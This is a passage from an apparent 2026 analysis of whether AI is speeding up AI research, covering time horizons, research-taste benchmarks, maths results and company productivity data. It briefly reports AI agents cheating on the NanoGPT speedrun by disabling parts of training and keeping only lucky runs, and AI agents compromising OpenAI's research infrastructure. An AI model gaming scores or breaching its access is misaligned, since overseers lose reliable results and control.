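On a 100-question test, the first two models would probably each score zero. The last two would seem to have gained a new ability, even though accuracy per step rose at the same pace throughout.

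Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two strict scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

This shows that a sharp rise in scores needn't reflect a sharp change inside the model. But strict scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a proof with one wrong step is invalid. If a task has 1,000 steps and the AI can't correct its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step gives it a 0.004% chance of success, 99.9% gives it 37%, and 99.99% gives it 90%. Gradual gains in reliability can therefore make an AI useful for long tasks quite suddenly, which may be one reason METR's time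 horizons have grown so fast.

Later work found that some jumps are real. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks developed a mechanism for copying earlier patterns in a text during a short period of training, and that they became much better at using earlier text at the same time. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tests until their average error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

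Some of these jumps are also predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used this to predict whether a model with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability without the extra training. This gives useful but short warning, since AI companies often increase compute more than fourfold. None of these studies found a model that suddenly improved at most things at once, which is what a discontinuity in general capability would look like.

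### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the closest example so far of AI suddenly becoming superhuman in a whole field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

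Ranking problems by mentions measures fame rather than importance or difficulty, and the count gives a modest result the same weight as a historic one. Companies probably also aimed their models at famous problems, so the share might be lower for obscure ones. In some cases, people did part of the work. Epoch AI, which keeps its own benchmark of open problems, refused to credit AI with one solution because the mathematicians couldn't say which of the main ideas were the model's.

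However, among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results aren't mostly lucky finds of exceptions to a rule.

One of the counterexamples disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns formulas, built only from addition and multiplication, that move the points in a space. If such a formula meets a simple condition, it never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. Mathematicians had suspected since 1939 that it also never does this to points farther apart, so that another formula of the same kind could always undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable found a formula that meets the condition but still sends different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence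 Tao noted that this counterexample was extremely quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of the same type as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for whole numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result in the release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

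The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a strip. A formula predicts roughly how many prime numbers there are below any number x, and the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on the formula's error. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver that narrows further up the strip. A paper in OpenAI's release ruled them out in a quarter of the strip, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). On 20 November Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis, which lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

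According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, with only a four-page note. The next day, Lean's community of users announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

### Did mathematical ability jump?

Progress over the three years before these results looks fast but fairly steady. Leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and nearly matched the world's best high-school students in competitions in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By the end of 2025 they were solving problems that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes as solvable only by top human experts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

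A count of solved open problems leaves out nearly all of this climb, because open problems are the ones that no person has solved. Similarly, planes set no record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way. Suppose people have solved every problem with a difficulty below 100, and AI gains ten points every six months. While it goes from 70 to 100, it solves no open problems. In the next six months it solves every problem between 100 and 110, which might have taken people decades. The count goes from zero to dozens, even though AI's ability grew at a constant rate.

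Real problems aren't ordered this neatly by difficulty. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model fully solved only about 6%. In early August, according to Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, mostly less interesting ones. But even a 6% success rate produces hundreds of results when attempts are cheap enough to make on every problem. Publishing them all on one day makes the change look more sudden than it was.

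A smooth crossing of the human level therefore seems the most likely explanation, but a real jump in the autumn is still possible. In August, METR found only three problems across five well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The largest results came within the following three and a half months. Someone would have to test several generations of models on the same problems with the same computing budget to tell a jump from a smooth crossing. Published success rates can't replace such a test because companies chose different problems each time.

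It is also unclear how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and reused it, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. Checking a proof in Lean removes most doubt about whether it is correct, but doesn't show why the theorem is true or where the idea might be useful. The objection would matter less if AI could build on AI's results without waiting for people. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which is an early sign of this.

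AI's effect on discovery has varied widely between fields. METR found that reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply by August. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 39 reports in about seven months, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR saw no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had made five of the improvements in that contest, and together they accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain.

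This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will advance rapidly wherever a computer can check the answer, since a program can time a training run as easily as it can check a proof. METR suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws, that some fields may suit language models better, or that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy can't explain the slow progress in the public contest, where anyone can use AI to look for a faster method and has good reason to publish it.

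## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

Results from public contests and lists of solved problems depend on who happened to try and how much they spent. Tests can control for this by giving AI and human experts the same research problem and comparing their results. In 2026, AI often matched or beat experts when a computer could score the work, but usually did worse when a person had to judge it.

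### Tasks that take people more than a day

The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

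P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length at which P is 50%. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour tasks. It also fails half of four-hour tasks, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean people can safely give it four hours of work.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

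Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gave the same rate early in 2026, up from a pre-2024 rate of about threefold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models' time horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this can't explain their rapid growth since then.

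The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who finished it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for failed attempts and other errors, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting the failures lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, because averaging only the successful times underestimates how hard a task is when some people fail it. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. He also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

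Models' abilities get harder to measure as they improve. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks of that length, as the post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At the current pace, the longest time horizon would pass 32 hours about a month after METR reported one of 27 hours.

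A more basic problem is that the tasks resemble only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have deliberately trained their models. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work.

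### Choosing which experiments to run

Time horizons reflect many skills at once. A researcher also needs what people in the field call taste, which includes knowing which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason AI might still need human involvement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do research after someone has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks covered areas such as selecting training data, pretraining and fine-tuning, and allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip. The model being tested couldn't write or run experiment code. It described each experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out and reported the result, so better programming skill alone gave a model no advantage.

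Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two of them attempted each task with the same budget and the same AI coder, and the best attempt became the baseline. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the AI needed 20, the AI's "compute multiplier" was 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

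A multiplier of 2.3 means that the AI needed less time to match an expert's result, not that its own results were 2.3 times as good. The models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This is compatible with the trend in the multiplier because the last hours of a run usually add little to the score. Suppose an expert reaches 91% of the final score in the first 20 hours and gains the rest in the next 20. An AI that is always 10% ahead matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. The multiplier still matters for the feedback loop, because getting the same result with half as much computing is like owning twice as many chips.

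More thinking may also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval included no gain, but if the effect is real, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit AI systems doing research somewhat less than it limits human researchers.

None of the AI's ideas were really new. Another model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments found none either. But the experts' submissions were also all adaptations or combinations of known methods, so this test can't show that people are more inventive than AI. The limit of forty hours on one chip may have made it hard for either to invent anything.

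The experts were better at judging whether a result was real, which is an important part of the job. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### What more money buys

TasteVal's budget was too small to show whether AI gets stuck after the easy improvements, as the apple-picking model predicts. METR drew partly on the apple-picking model to design its experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. For that experiment, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

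METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as a test, the public contest in which AI's contributions have been fairly small so far. The test is demanding because people have already worked on the problem for so long. METR (2026) reports that by March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, and that Muon, a training method they invented, had been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

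METR then ran AI agents six times from the March record and spent more than $10,000. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have made training about 4% faster. The longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make gains, but these disappeared when METR ran their programs again, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the better models' changes were usable but dismissed most of them as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

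The human cost is a rough guess, and METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A bigger limitation is that METR's study didn't include Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 and Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3, so Opus 5.5 might also keep finding improvements for longer on NanoGPT.

PostTrainBench tests a later stage of training. An AI agent gets one chip for ten hours and has to improve a small open-weight model. Jack Clark's *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, gives these scores:

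| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, running Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

Locus is software from the start-up Intology that organises a model's research. It added more than ten points to Opus 5's score without changing the model, so testing a model on its own can underestimate what it could do in a company with good tools.

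When Intology removed the ten-hour limit, Locus scored 51.6% and beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which people had trained to follow instructions. This took over 4,000 hours of chip time, about 400 times the standard allowance. The comparison also favours Locus because its score comes from several models, whereas the official release is a single model that has to do everything. Still, the result shows that AI could turn a lot of extra computing into better models, which the agents in the NanoGPT study mostly failed to do.

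### People working with AI

In all of these tests AI works alone, but most researchers use it as a tool. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. AI from early 2025 slowed them down by 19%, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. People still cite this result against claims of rapid acceleration, but the models in the trial are now far out of date.

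In a more recent METR study, by contrast, people estimated that AI made them about twice as productive, and Anthropic's staff have given even higher estimates. METR recommends a great deal of caution in interpreting these self-reports. METR also considers an accurate new experiment very difficult to run, so no later trial has measured the effect as directly as the 2025 trial did.

### Research without a score

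TasteVal has the cleanest comparison of research with and without a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so the models had to make their own tests of progress, as researchers often do. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and unlike the models, the experts in the baseline could see their scores. If Opus 5.5's multiplier also fell by about half, the model would be roughly level with the experts.

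Models do even worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so 60% on only 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from chance. However, the test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked out best.

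METR's tests of judgement may already show some improvement. A year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, it rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, expects it to remain hard to establish trends on such tasks.

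One likely reason for these uneven results is that reinforcement learning works best on answers that a computer can check. Another is that a model can try many ideas and keep the best one when its attempts are scored. Neither reinforcement learning nor repeated attempts help much with choosing a research direction that might take a year to produce results.

### What a closed research loop would need

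In a closed loop, AI would choose the research problems, run the experiments, decide what worked and build the next model with little or no human help. These tests suggest that AI can already do much of the middle of this process about as well as experts, as long as someone provides a good way to score the results. The loop could therefore close first for goals that are easy to score, such as faster training, which would produce the narrow kind of acceleration described earlier.

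Mistakes about what worked could add up in such a loop. Suppose an AI accepts 20 changes that each seem to make training 1% faster, but half of these gains are noise. It will expect a 22% gain and get about 10%, and may then build on ideas that never worked. METR's staff caught this problem with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 by rerunning the models' programs. An AI lab could make its agents do the same, but repeated runs take more computing power, which is especially expensive for the largest models.

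Whether the loop can sustain itself also depends on how much human judgement remains in it. Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, treating better choices of experiments as extra experimental compute. If AI ran all of a lab's research, progress would keep accelerating for most plausible values of the return to better AI researchers, the model's other main parameter. If people still received a third of research spending, progress would keep accelerating only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Large labs probably already exceed that share, since experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

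The key question is how quickly AI's judgement will improve. Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of both the older and the newer model, so models may be improving at a similar rate with and without a score. At one doubling every three months, losing half its multiplier puts a model only about three months behind. But models seem to be improving more slowly at another part of judgement, predicting how experiments will turn out. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best closed only half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, models won't close 90% of the gap until about October 2030.

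## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Tests by outsiders can't show how much AI speeds up work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic and OpenAI published some internal data in 2026, but most of it measures how much staff use AI or how much they produce, rather than how quickly the research advances.

Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so coding agents are almost certainly the main reason for the rise. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

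Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved four years of work only if Anthropic would otherwise have paid someone to make them.

### Claude's research decisions

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on real work. From sessions in which researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It then had Claude models propose the next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of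 the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Claude makes better decisions than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well nine times out of ten, Claude's suggestion would be better in about 24% of cases (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 64%). Claude could still be a useful second opinion if researchers can tell which of its suggestions are better.

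Claude did much better on a research problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

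### What "four times as productive" means

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, an interpretation discussed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

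METR (2026) got lower answers when it asked 349 technical workers a more careful question. They said AI made them a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's main task from eight hours to six, and the researcher spends the other two hours building a dashboard that would have taken 16 hours by hand. Without AI, both tasks would have taken 24 hours instead of eight, so the researcher seems three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as one hour of the main task, the day's work is only about 1.1 times as valuable.

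Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the new survey responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

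Part of the gap between METR's figures and Anthropic's could still reflect a real difference between the two groups. More than a third of METR's respondents were academics or PhD students, while Anthropic's staff had a stronger model that the public couldn't use. METR's respondents also reported a rising gain in value when asked the same question about different dates, from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026.

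### From faster coding to faster research

Because of Amdahl's law, even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten days, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding then takes half a day and the rest still five days, so the whole project is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding were instant, the project would be only twice as fast.

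Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. It now has Claude check every proposed change too, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Experiments also need chips. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. It thought that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of productivity, the 40-fold figure implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

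Anthropic's staff also overestimated some of Mythos Preview's achievements. In the first weeks of internal use, several claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In another, it finished an optimization task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

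Anthropic has also relied heavily on small surveys in its safety decisions. In a survey of 18 staff, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, though four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic had earlier found that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate such jobs, but METR pointed out in a review that this finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 people. Anthropic had used that survey because its models had already reached the top scores on most of its tests.

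### OpenAI's use of its own agents

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post that launched the model of that name, reports that the share of research compute spent on running AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Staff use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), grew about 22-fold in the same period. OpenAI says these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

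Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But an hour of agent work isn't necessarily worth an hour of human work, and agents did very little high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

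The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. Some of that rise probably came from the company's large increase in computing power. Researchers also asked other teams for less technical help, which is a better sign that they were saving time. One team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came.

### Has overall progress sped up?

If AI were making research much faster, models should be improving faster too. Their improvement did speed up in 2024, but AI is very unlikely to have been the main cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

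Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Some of the models that set the pace were:

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
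| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

Each score could be off by a few points, about as much as the trend adds in three months, so even a doubling in the speed of progress would take several months to confirm. The number of releases is also a poor measure of speed, because a company can make the same 14-point gain in two releases or in 14.

Anthropic's generally available models improved at a similar pace until at least May 2026. They gained 16 points in the 15 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, or about 13 points a year. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and did not release generally, scored 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. That put it about five months ahead of the trend.

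To measure the change in pace, Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its later ones. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it began. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had produced the gains, without significant help from AI. It gave outside reviewers more detail but did not make the research public. The score also couldn't reflect any help from Mythos Preview itself, which could only speed up work on later models.

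One outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours. That looks much too high, since seven months later the best public models reached only 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, scored only about a point above Anthropic's old trend. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show whether progress on Anthropic's best models had slowed again.

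By October there was better evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, but its estimate was higher than Anthropic's published one, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models, according to the website Globaia. A doubling is also more than Anthropic's April reasoning would predict, since raising the 12-fold uplift that staff later reported to the power of 0.19 gives progress about 1.6 times as fast. Either researchers' productivity matters more than Anthropic thought, or something else, such as more chips for experiments, also contributed.

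### Models held back from release

An AI company can be several months further ahead than its public release dates suggest. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May, was still less capable than Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). So for at least three months, Anthropic's researchers worked with a better model than most customers could use.

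Governments can also delay a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, then released it generally on 9 July. Safety concerns can slow training too, as when Anthropic recently decided to delay its next large run.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system that its training runs relied on, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted it to more secure computers. Over the next week, the compute used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's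 research as a whole.

### Targets for automated researchers

In 2025 OpenAI set goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. It now says it has met the first goal. By "intern" it means AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is believable for heavily supervised work, given how often people had to step in on much shorter tasks. OpenAI hasn't published a test that would let outsiders check it.

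The second goal is much harder, because people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has mixed feelings about the speed of this work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures.

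Other companies' leaders have been less precise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). In mid-2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to be well below its human engineers at AI research.

### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Cunningham and colleagues have a similar list of figures for estimating the strength of the feedback loop. These would be among the most useful:

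| Unpublished figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Compute for training, experiments and AI researchers | Whether experiments still limit progress |
| Spending on compute compared with staff | Whether companies are replacing researchers with chips |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How much of the progress comes from better algorithms |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Which parts of the work still need people |
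| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI makes discoveries or mainly carries out people's ideas |
| Errors in AI's work at each level of human review | Whether faster research is also less reliable |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much control people have given up |

No single figure would be enough to measure how far AI has automated research. For example, a company might spend more on chips because AI was replacing researchers or because its researchers needed to run more experiments. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share it confidentially with auditors or governments, which could then publish industry averages.

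An experiment could measure AI's effect more directly. METR suggests taking AI tools away from randomly chosen workers for a month, mainly to find out how much pay they would accept in exchange. An AI company could use the same method to compare research output. It would have to take the tools away from whole teams rather than individuals, because a researcher without AI could use code that colleagues wrote with it, and a researcher with AI might have to wait for colleagues who lack it.

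## Forecasts, surveys and changes of mind among experts

Figures from inside AI companies describe current research, so any estimate of when a takeoff might happen, or how fast it would be, also depends on judgement. Informed people disagree widely. In spring 2026 the typical member of a large expert panel expected AI to match skilled professionals across office work around 2050. In November one well-known group of forecasters expected AI to replace all human AI researchers in 2027. The two groups answered different questions, but that explains only part of the gap.

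### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

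Most people at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

Company staff said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss AI self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Both cultures could distort people's judgement. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to take jobs at AI companies, which need investors to expect it too.

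The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who found the subject silly had little reason to accept. The team found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement".

Some of their expectations have held up well. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often thought good ideas would be harder for AI. Tests in 2026 found roughly the same. Some expected AI to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more, and public models have since reached 27 hours on METR's tasks. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four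 expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Anthropic has since held back Mythos Preview while selling the weaker Opus 4.8.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in fields other than AI. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten of them, and eight experts in forecasting AI, whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The two organizations measured progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling both quadruples effective compute.

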